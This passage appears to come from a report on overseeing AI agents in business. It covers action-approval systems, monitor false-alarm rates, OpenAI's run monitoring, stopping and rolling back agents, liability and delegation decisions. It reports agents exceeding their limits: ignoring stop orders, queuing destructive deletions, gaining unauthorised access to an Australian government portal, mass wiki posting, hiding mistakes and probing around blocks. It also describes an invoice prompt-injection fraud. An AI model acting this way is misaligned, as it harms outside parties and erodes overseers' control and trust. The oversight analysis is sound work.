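A command that deletes temporary files in one project may delete the source code in another, because its effect depends on the files it uses. According to *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer that reads only the command's text can't distinguish the two cases. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

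On a benchmark of 682 coding tasks, agents caused harm in 19.7 percent of tasks without any approval step, 14.8 to 18.8 percent with reviewers that read only text, and 6.7 percent with Caper. Wu and colleagues also built pairs of tasks with identical commands, one harmful and one safe. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8 percent of the safe versions without the report of effects and 1.0 percent with it. The median decision took 3.2 seconds.

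The invoice agent's payment system could provide a similar preview. Before any money moved, it could show that a proposed batch would pay one supplier twice or pay for more goods than were delivered. It couldn't show whether the supplier would later return the money, because that happens outside the company's systems.

### The base-rate calculation

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful actions raises 9 correct alarms and misses one. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,990 harmless actions, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 0.9 percent of all its alarms are correct.

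More generally, if h of N actions are harmful, the monitor catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = hc / (hc + (N − h)f)

Half the alarms in this example would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell from 1 percent to about 0.009 percent, or one harmless action in 11,000.

Spending three minutes on each of the 1,009 alarms would take about 50 hours, a day's work for more than six clerks. The clerks would also see about 111 false alarms for every real one, which could cause the same fatigue as approval prompts. If they recognised real problems at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about one of the nine.

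Auto mode shows how much a second check can help. Applying Anthropic's error rates to the same 100,000 actions gives these daily averages:

| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the example | 9.0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Auto mode's first check alone | 9.3 | 8,499 | 0.7 |
| Auto mode's two checks together | 8.3 | 400 | 1.7 |

The second check removes about 8,100 false alarms a day but misses about one more harmful action. That is worthwhile if the missed action is a duplicate payment of $50, but probably not if it is a transfer of $50,000. The company could send large transfers straight from the first check to a clerk.

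Ranking alarms by severity changes the order in which people review them but doesn't make the monitor more accurate. Suppose the company first reviews alarms about large payments and changes to suppliers' bank details, and these include 50 of the false alarms and 6 of the 9 real ones. Those 56 alarms take less than three hours to review. The other three real alarms are among the 953 less urgent ones. They can wait if each concerns a small, isolated payment, but a small error that the agent repeats every day can become expensive. Grouping similar alarms and reviewing a random sample of the less urgent ones would help reviewers find such repeated errors.

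### Review of whole runs at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a monitor to review whole runs of the coding agents its staff use, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a secondary account from AiNews. The review covers the conversation, chains of thought, tool calls and their results. The monitor assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a run and alerts security staff to possible problems.

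In about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which people then reviewed. Many of these came from deliberate tests by OpenAI. No run triggered an alert at the highest level. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for staff to investigate each one.

The low number of alerts does not show that the monitor misses little. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported and some they hadn't, but employees are most likely to report obvious problems. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently estimate the miss rate in real use. It could get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of the runs the monitor cleared, but the sample would need to be very large if problems are as rare as the alerts suggest. Less than 0.1 percent of the agents' activity, mostly from custom or local set-ups,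 was outside the monitor's coverage.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and someone noticing it. If a monitor reviews a run only after it ends, the delay includes the rest of the run as well as the review time. For example, if an agent makes a bad payment one minute into a four-hour run and the review takes 30 minutes, the alert arrives almost four and a half hours after the payment. Longer runs increase this delay, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

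Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used published documents to analyse how a typical AI developer might control its own coding agents. The weaknesses they identified included a 30-minute monitoring delay, which is long given how fast agents act, and people's limited capacity to review the volume of code changes.

The delay a company can tolerate depends on the agent's permissions. If the invoice agent's payments wait a day before the money leaves, a clerk who gets the alert after four hours can still cancel them all. Without that wait or a daily limit, the agent could make 180 payments, at ten seconds each, in the 30 minutes the monitor takes.

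Checking actions before they happen avoids this delay, and OpenAI plans to do so for high-risk actions. But false alarms then interrupt the work. Auto mode reduces the interruption by telling the agent why an action was blocked, so it can look for a safer method. The agent may instead keep looking for a way around the restriction. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach and could no longer tell whether it respected the limit. Auto mode therefore returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if no user is present.

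### Why stopping is hard

An agent may not stop when told to. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and continued after she told it to stop. An instruction to stop is no more binding than any other, so a company needs a control in the harness that ends the agent's loop.

Ending the loop prevents new tool calls, but other systems may continue jobs they have already accepted. Suppose that by 10 a.m. the invoice agent has scheduled 40 payments, asked a cloud service to send supplier records to an outside accountant, and passed the electricity bills to a second agent. Closing the first agent's program would leave all of this work running. To stop it, the finance team would need to:

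1. End the loops of the invoice agent and any agents it started.
2. Suspend their credentials, so that no remaining program can use them to make new requests.
3. Cancel the open jobs in each system from a staff account, since the suspended accounts may no longer be able to.
4. Compare each system's records with the agents' logs to find out what has already taken effect.

The third step can be slow because each system may have its own administrator and cancellation deadline. It is easier if every job is labelled with the identifier of the run that created it. Without these identifiers, the team may have to choose between cancelling every recent payment, including those made by clerks, and leaving some of the agent's payments in place.

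Stopping an agent too quickly can also cause damage. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across roughly 2,000 groups in a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed the training work of hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands, but a person rushing to stop a faulty agent could make a similar mistake. Stopping an agent halfway through an update may leave some supplier records in the old format and others in the new one, so the team needs to know which records the agent changed.

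Someone must also have the authority to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents they studied named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who could pause or restrict it. Companies may assign that responsibility internally without publishing it. A warning doesn't stop an agent if nobody acts on it, as happened in June when OpenAI's on-call team let the hacking test continue. A finance department could let the clerk on duty suspend the invoice agent without a manager's approval, since suspending it by mistake for an hour would usually only delay some payments.

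### What a company can undo

Rollback restores a system to an earlier saved state. Caper can do this for files because it saves a copy of the sandbox before each command. But Wu and colleagues note that restoring the sandbox can't undo a network request or a change to a remote service, so they disabled network access.

They also tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent the file changes its commands have made and lets it reverse them. On the tasks built around hidden harm, the agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 runs. The harm remained in 33 of the 36 runs where it reversed nothing. With YoloFS, harm remained in 21.2 percent of tasks on the larger benchmark, compared with 19.7 percent without approval. The difference is small and the two arrangements used different harnesses, so it doesn't show that YoloFS made the agent more dangerous. It does suggest that reversing file changes gives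 little protection against harms such as a leaked password.

| Action | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Change a file in the sandbox | Restore the saved copy |
| Delete a database | Restore it from a separate backup, though recent entries may be missing |
| Schedule a payment | Cancel it before the money leaves |
| Complete a bank transfer | Ask the bank or recipient to return it |
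| Change a supplier's bank details | Restore the old details, then check every payment made in the meantime |
| Send confidential data to an outsider | Ask for its deletion and replace any exposed passwords |

Some actions have lasting effects even if they can technically be reversed. If an agent cancels an order for chairs, a clerk can place it again, but the supplier may have sold the chairs to someone else. A company can test its recovery plan by having an agent make known changes in a copy of its systems and measuring how long staff take to find and reverse them.

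*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval system that classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The system always blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users in the prompt whether they could recover from the action. If 970 of the invoice agent's 1,000 daily payments go to familiar suppliers and wait a day before leaving, a clerk might have to approve only the other 30, which go to new suppliers or leave immediately. Ten minutes for each payment would give the clerk time to open the invoice and telephone the supplier about its bank details, and all 30 would take five hours.

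## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the furniture supplier sends an invoice for $9,000 of desks that the company ordered and received. A fraudster has broken into the supplier's email account and added a note with new bank details. The invoice agent treats the note as an instruction, changes the supplier's record and requests the payment, which a clerk approves. Three weeks later, the supplier asks for its money.

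The company now has to find out what happened, whose decisions allowed it and who bears the loss. The provider, the company as deployer and the clerk as user all had a part in the payment. An integrator, a firm that connects agents to a customer's systems, also had a part because it had set up the agent's account.

### Records of the run

The company can reconstruct the payment only from records that somebody kept at the time.

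| Record | What it should contain | What it might show here |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The agent, its account and the run | The invoice agent made the change, not a clerk with the same login |
| Authority | Who delegated the task, the limits they set and the account's permissions at the time | The manager delegated payments only, but the account could also edit bank details |
| Model version | The exact model, harness version and settings | The provider had replaced the model six days earlier |
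| Instructions | Everything in the model's context, including documents and any shortened account of earlier work | The fraudster's note, word for word |
| Tool calls | Each request, its result and the time | A change of bank details at 10:02 and a payment at 10:03 |
| Approvals | Who approved, what the prompt displayed and how long it was open | The clerk saw the supplier's name and the amount, but not the new account number |

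The harness should store these records where the agent can't change them, and the company can compare them with the bank's log. The chain of thought may add a clue, although it can omit the real cause. The approval record should contain more than the clerk's name and the time, or the payment will look like her mistake.

Disputes over an agent's actions can begin long after the run. English law, for example, generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract. But a full record of the run contains suppliers' bank details and staff emails, so a company that keeps it for years has to restrict who can read it.

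### Why running the agent again may not reproduce the payment

An investigator might give the agent the same invoice again and find that this time it refers the new bank details to a clerk. The difference could come from random sampling or from changes since the original run, such as a fraud warning added to the supplier's record or the provider retiring the model.

Turning off random sampling doesn't always make a model's answers repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling off and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests from many users in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes how the computer rounds its calculations. A tiny difference can make the model choose a different word, and the rest of the answer then diverges.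 The researchers made all 1,000 answers identical by rewriting the software, though this slowed the model, but a deployer that uses a provider's servers can't do this itself.

A more useful test starts from the recorded context just before the agent changed the bank details and uses copies of the business systems. The investigator can compare repeated runs with and without the fraudster's note, as with the final notice on the chair invoice. If the agent never changes the details in 200 runs with the note, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent by the rule of three. So a provider's failure to reproduce the payment does not show that the log is wrong.

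### Decisions that allowed the payment

The records may show that all four parties contributed. The provider's model followed text an outsider had written. The integrator gave the agent a clerk's standard role, which included editing supplier records. The company accepted that role and switched off the one-day delay on payments to catch up on late invoices. The clerk approved the request without calling the supplier.

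If any one of these had been missing, the payment would probably have failed or been caught, so causation alone does not determine who should pay. Courts usually also ask who owed a duty of care, what that person knew, and what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. The integrator could have removed the editing permission in minutes. The provider knows that its model sometimes follows injected text, but it cannot know which permissions each customer grants.

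Providers' warnings affect who is responsible for an agent's actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The guide tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions because the service can miss problems. An integrator that removed the approval step would find it harder to blame OpenAI afterwards. The guide also says that a flag from the service does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions, so a flag alone would be weak evidence against the provider.

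### Liability to outsiders

The company probably still owes the supplier $9,000, since it paid somebody else. Because the supplier's mailbox was hacked, the company may be able to argue that the supplier should share the loss. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a US car dealer wired about $736,000 to a fraudster who was using the selling dealer's email account. A federal appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to decide which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud. People made that payment, but a court could ask the same question when an agent pays.

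A company is unlikely to escape responsibility for its agent by treating it as a separate party. The dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) began when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

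Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt, the passenger who brought the claim, had kept a screenshot of the conversation, while the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

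The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than an action such as a payment. But its reasoning would easily apply to an agent that promises a refund.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was partly at fault. The law does not set out how a provider, an integrator and a deployer should divide the loss.

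### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on record-keeping and supervision apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, but it might if the company also used it to decide which consumers could buy on credit.

For a high-risk system, Article 12 requires automatic logging throughout the system's life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also suspend use of the system if they believe it presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and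 keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The logging duty would not guarantee a complete reconstruction even then. Article 12 gives the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks, but for most systems it does not list what they must contain. A company could log every payment without keeping the text of the fraudster's note.

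### What the EU's product liability law leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a contract cannot exclude this liability. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

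The directive gives the furniture buyer almost no help. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so a company cannot. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but not a purely financial loss such as a misdirected $9,000. It also excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them.

For example, if the new rules had applied when the coding agent deleted a user's photographs and client work, and the agent was defective, the user might have recovered the value of the photographs but not of the client work.

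Companies therefore have to rely on contracts and national negligence laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Liability caps and insurance

Providers' contracts usually limit what a customer can recover. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's services agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms capped most claims at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but that promise would not cover a payment to a fraudster.

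If a contract caps the provider's liability at the fees paid, a company that has paid $24,000 can recover at most that amount. If a fault cost it $180,000, it would bear at least $156,000 itself, even if the provider was clearly to blame. Some legal systems let courts set aside unreasonable caps, but a business that accepted standard terms cannot count on that. The company may get a higher limit from the integrator, whose fees depend on how much work it takes to fit the agent to the company's systems.

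Liability caps have a reasonable purpose, which is to keep prices down. A provider that charges a few cents for a task does not know whether the customer will use the agent to summarise an email or send $1 million, so unlimited liability would raise the price of both. But a cap also reduces the provider's financial incentive to prevent rare, expensive failures, and the deployer often knows too little about the model to prevent them itself.

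Insurance may not cover the remainder. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, which rules out claims arising from almost any actual or alleged use of AI. Crime insurance sometimes covers the loss when a fraudster tricks an employee into sending money. Whether it also covers the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent depends on how the policy defines the person deceived.

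The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, had begun offering a new kind of AI insurance through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first measures how well the AI performs, and the policy can pay if performance falls below that level, for example from 95 to 85 percent accuracy. A single bad payment by an agent might not be covered if its overall performance has not fallen. A buyer would need to ask whether the policy covers isolated errors, prompt injection and actions outside the agent's scope.

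### The Medicare portal

In Australia's Medicare case, OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer, so it was clear whose agent was involved. Even so, the people affected waited about 12 weeks to hear about it.

OpenAI told an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had difficulty finding the information and took unauthorised actions. The model gained non-public access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, then ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

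Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows the response through emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public |
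| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. The news then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A rule requiring OpenAI to report as soon as it knew would have eliminated only the four-week reporting delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

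Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, but the extra month did not produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. But OpenAI's public statement of 28 September, as Gibson quotes it, lists credentials among the material the model retrieved. An early notice may well contain mistakes too, but it lets the recipient take the portal offline while the investigation continues.

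OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon also promised the hearing that OpenAI would notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he claimed that real-time monitoring had since let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

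OpenAI is unlikely to face penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not settle whether there was an offence.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government also plans an AI regulator and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless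 it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecution does not have to prove that managers intended the bribe. Under a similar offence for AI, a court would not have to decide what an agent intended.

### Rules for disclosing misbehaviour

A deployer can learn from incidents at other companies only if someone reports them. In September 2026, researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials had known about the episode. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company later said it had not disclosed the episode because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

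Existing rules did not clearly require OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The company has signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident fits neither category cleanly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws would not cover such events either.

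OpenAI published voluntary rules on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how they work. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff then assign it to one of these tracks:

- OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It will publish those needing a minor investigation within 12 business days.
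- Cases needing a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving other organisations, have a longer process with no fixed limit.

Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

These rules would probably have set no fixed deadline for the Medicare case, because it was complex and involved another organisation. Two days after the rules were published, a member of the minister's staff was trying to work out which deadline applied. The head of information security at Services Australia, the victim, wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A provider can usually notify an affected organisation privately much sooner than it can inform the public. A deployer can ask for a contract that requires its provider to send this private notice within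 a set number of hours.

OpenAI released six reports with the rules, including one about models that hid mistakes and invented missing data. The Business Times notes OpenAI's warning that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The reports also depend on OpenAI looking for the behaviour. Information Age reports that by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review old runs and had notified over 100 organisations. A provider that never looked would have nothing to disclose and might appear safer. Australia plans to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which could reduce the incentive not to look.

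### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict and influence it. A machine that learns from experience does not follow rules that its programmers wrote. Neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be responsible for it.

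Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning while they work. A company's model usually stays fixed between updates, but it is opaque enough that his point about prediction still applies.

One reply is that the deployer chose to delegate the task. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design and use such machines and how to assign responsibility for them. On this view, the furniture buyer did not need to foresee the fraudster's exact words to be responsible, because it let the agent change bank details knowing that outsiders write invoices and that agents sometimes follow instructions in them. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, made a similar point when he told reporters that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was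 loaded".

The reply works well for foreseeable failures but less well for strange ones, such as the secret email-copying scripts that OpenAI's agent prepared while writing about health. If this had happened at a company that had tested the agent carefully and restricted its access, it would be hard to say what the managers should have foreseen. The company could still owe compensation to anyone harmed, because the law often makes people pay for damage from risky activities, such as keeping a dangerous animal, even when they took every precaution.

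A gap in blame can therefore exist without a gap in compensation. Contracts may assign the loss in a way that has little to do with fault. If the provider's liability cap is low and the insurer excludes losses caused by AI, the deployer bears most of the loss, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. The deployer's choice to delegate is a weaker reason for it to bear the loss if the provider knew of a fault in the model and did not disclose it.

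### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame even if they had little control, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

Part of this pattern appeared in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to supervise its drivers, whose job was to watch a car that usually drove itself.

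The clerk who approved the $9,000 payment could become a crumple zone too. Her name is on the approval, and dismissing her would be easier for the company than admitting it had given the agent too much access. But in Anthropic's experiment, about 86 percent of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so another clerk might well have approved the payment too. She also had less information than the testers, because the prompt did not show the new account number.

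The EU AI Act offers some protection against this by requiring that overseers have training and authority, but only for high-risk systems. A company can go further by recording, before an agent starts work, which manager is responsible for its permissions and what the clerk is expected to check. If the prompt had shown the change of bank details and the clerk had had ten minutes to phone the supplier, it would be fairer to hold her responsible for not calling.

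## Deciding which tasks to delegate

The clerk might have caught the $9,000 fraud with a ten-minute phone call, but few companies have time to make a call for every payment. A company has to decide which of its agent's actions a person should review, which the agent can take alone and which it should never take.

### The cost of a review and the loss it averts

Reviewing an action makes financial sense if the review costs less than the loss it averts on average. Let c be the cost of one review, p the chance that the action is a harmful error, d the share of such errors that review catches, and L the loss from an error that gets through. The company should review the action when

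c < p × d × L

Suppose a clerk takes five minutes to review a payment and her time costs $48 an hour, so c is $4. The agent makes a harmful error in one payment in 2,000, and she catches 60 percent of these errors. If an error loses the whole payment, reviewing a $5,000 payment prevents an average loss of $1.50 (1/2,000 × 0.6 × $5,000), which is less than the $4 cost of the review. Reviewing a $50,000 payment prevents an average loss of $15, so it is worth doing. Review breaks even for a payment of about $13,300.

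The result depends heavily on the quality of the review. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If the clerk did no better, reviewing a $50,000 payment would avert an average loss of $3.40. A ten-minute call to the supplier that cost $8 and caught 90 percent of errors would avert an average of $22.50 on the same payment, a better return than the five-minute check.

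The chance of error also differs between kinds of payment, which a company would miss if it set its review threshold by amount alone. At one error in 2,000, a call about an ordinary $9,000 invoice averts about $4 in expected losses, less than the $8 the call costs. But if one in 50 invoices with new bank details were fraudulent, a call about one for the same amount would avert $162.

The company rarely knows p. If its agent has completed 1,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three supports only a failure rate below 3 in 1,000. At that rate, reviewing a $5,000 payment would avert an expected loss of $9, so uncertainty alone can justify a review that would not be worth its cost if the rate were known to be 1 in 2,000. The true value of the review may be far below this upper estimate, but early reviews also produce the evidence that later allows the company to stop them.

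### Ruin and losses to outsiders

Delegating a task can save money on average and still expose the company to a loss it would not survive. Suppose an agent handles customer records at a company with $2 million in assets. Each run saves $30 but has a one-in-a-million chance of a leak that does $10 million of damage. The average loss is only $10 per run, so the rule seems to favour delegation. With 10,000 runs a year, the company saves $300,000 but has a 1 percent chance of going bankrupt each year. An insurer could spread that risk over thousands of companies, but a bankrupt company has no later savings to make up for its loss. A company should therefore use permissions to prevent losses it could not survive, and then apply the rule to the remaining risks.

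In this example, the company can lose no more than its $2 million, so its customers bear the other $8 million. A $4 review that caught 60 percent of leaks would avert an average of $6 in losses per run, but only $1.20 of that would be the company's, so a company that counted only its own losses would skip a worthwhile review. Liability law makes the company bear some of its customers' losses, but only those that the victims can prove and the company can pay. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list had not agreed to take any risk, and the agent's owner lost nothing.

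Averages can also mislead when errors occur together or depend on the size of the loss. At one error in 2,000, an agent that makes 100,000 payments of $5,000 will make about 50 errors. A single misunderstanding could cause all 50 and lose the company $250,000 in an afternoon. Fraudsters prefer large payments, so p may be highest where L is highest.

### Sorting tasks

The rule needs an estimate of p, which is usually the hardest number to get. A company can sort many tasks without that estimate by considering whether it can undo the action, how much it could lose, and how easily someone can check the result.

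| Task | Can the company undo it? | Possible loss | How hard is it to check? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming invoices by supplier | Yes | A short delay | Easy | Agent acts alone, staff check a sample |
| Pay a known supplier $800 after a one-day wait | Yes, for a day | $800 | Easy, since software can compare the documents | Agent acts alone within limits |
| Pay a new supplier $40,000 | Rarely | $40,000 | Moderate, with a phone call | Clerk approves |
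| Withhold $30,000 over faulty desks | Partly | The money and the supplier's goodwill | Hard | Agent collects the evidence, manager decides |
| Delete old accounting records | Only from a backup | Large | Hard | Agent has no permission |

The easier a task is to check, the more work the company saves by delegating it. A program can confirm in a second that an invoice matches its order. But a manager checking whether faulty desks justify withholding $30,000 would have to read the same emails and look at the same photographs she would need to decide the matter herself. The agent can still save her time by finding those emails and photographs.

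The same agent can have a different degree of autonomy for each of these tasks. Amit Verma, head of technology at the AI company Neuron7.ai, recommends letting some actions run directly, requiring confirmation for others and keeping the rest unavailable to the model (quoted in Das and Aryan, 2026, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*).

Some tasks do not need an agent. If a landlord charges the same rent every month, for example, a standing order will pay it more reliably than an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. In Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core*, Kim Huffman, chief information officer of the software company Workiva, suggests starting with processes that a company has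 already automated. This lowers the risk, but an agent also adds least to these processes.

### Staged delegation

If the company widens the invoice agent's authority in phases, the stages might be:

| Stage | Agent | Staff | Evidence for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Recommends a decision on each invoice | Make their own decision, then compare | Few disagreements in which the agent was wrong |
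| Prepare | Fills in the payment | Approve each payment | Enough correct payments of the relevant size, and no action outside scope |
| Act with a delay | Requests payments within limits | Check a sample before the money leaves | A low error rate over several months, including the year-end rush |
| Act unsupervised | Pays within limits | Audit a sample afterwards | |

In the first stage, staff should decide before they see the agent's recommendation, because otherwise they may simply agree with it.

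The decision rule shows how much evidence the company needs before it stops reviewing every payment. Review stops paying when p falls below c/(d × L). After n clean tests, the rule of three puts p below 3/n, so the company needs

n = 3 × d × L / c

With the clerk's figures, a $1,000 limit requires 450 clean payments and a $10,000 limit requires 4,500.

These numbers assume that someone checked each payment thoroughly. If the only check was the clerk's usual review, which misses 40 percent of errors, some of the "clean" payments were probably wrong. The company would then need 750 payments without a detected error for the lower limit and 7,500 for the higher one. An agent may behave better when its context shows that a clerk will review its work. The company can reduce this effect by choosing the sample after the agent has acted and giving the agent no sign of which payments are in it.

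Amplitude, which makes software for analysing how people use digital products, expanded the work of its IT support agent in steps. It began with seven simple, low-impact jobs, such as adding people to online teams. Its vice president Vikram Singhvi told Harvard Business Review Analytic Services that these jobs made up 40 percent of the company's support tickets, and that it then started on the next seven. In the same report, the venture capitalist Michael Collins compares an agent to a junior employee who earns trust over time. The comparison supports starting small, but it no longer applies when the agent's model changes.

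A company therefore also needs triggers for moving an agent back. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and keeping an earlier version to return to. Suitable triggers for the invoice agent would be:

- The provider updates the model, or the company changes the agent's instructions, tools or permissions.
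- The agent acts outside its scope, even if the company loses no money.
- The error rate in the sample rises above the level at which review pays.
- The work changes, for example because the company starts buying from another country.
- A safeguard stops working, such as the one-day wait before payment.

The company should normally suspend an agent that acts outside its scope. After a model update, the company could repeat its tests and have clerks approve payments again for a while.

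Frequent updates make the last stage hard to reach. A company that makes 100 large payments each working day would need nine weeks to collect 4,500 clean ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The company could keep the older model while its provider still offers it, or replay old invoices through the new one to collect evidence faster. If neither is possible, it may have to keep approving its largest payments indefinitely.

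### What companies report doing

Surveys suggest that companies have adopted agents faster than they have given them authority. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell AI products or advice, so they benefit if managers believe their companies have a problem to solve.

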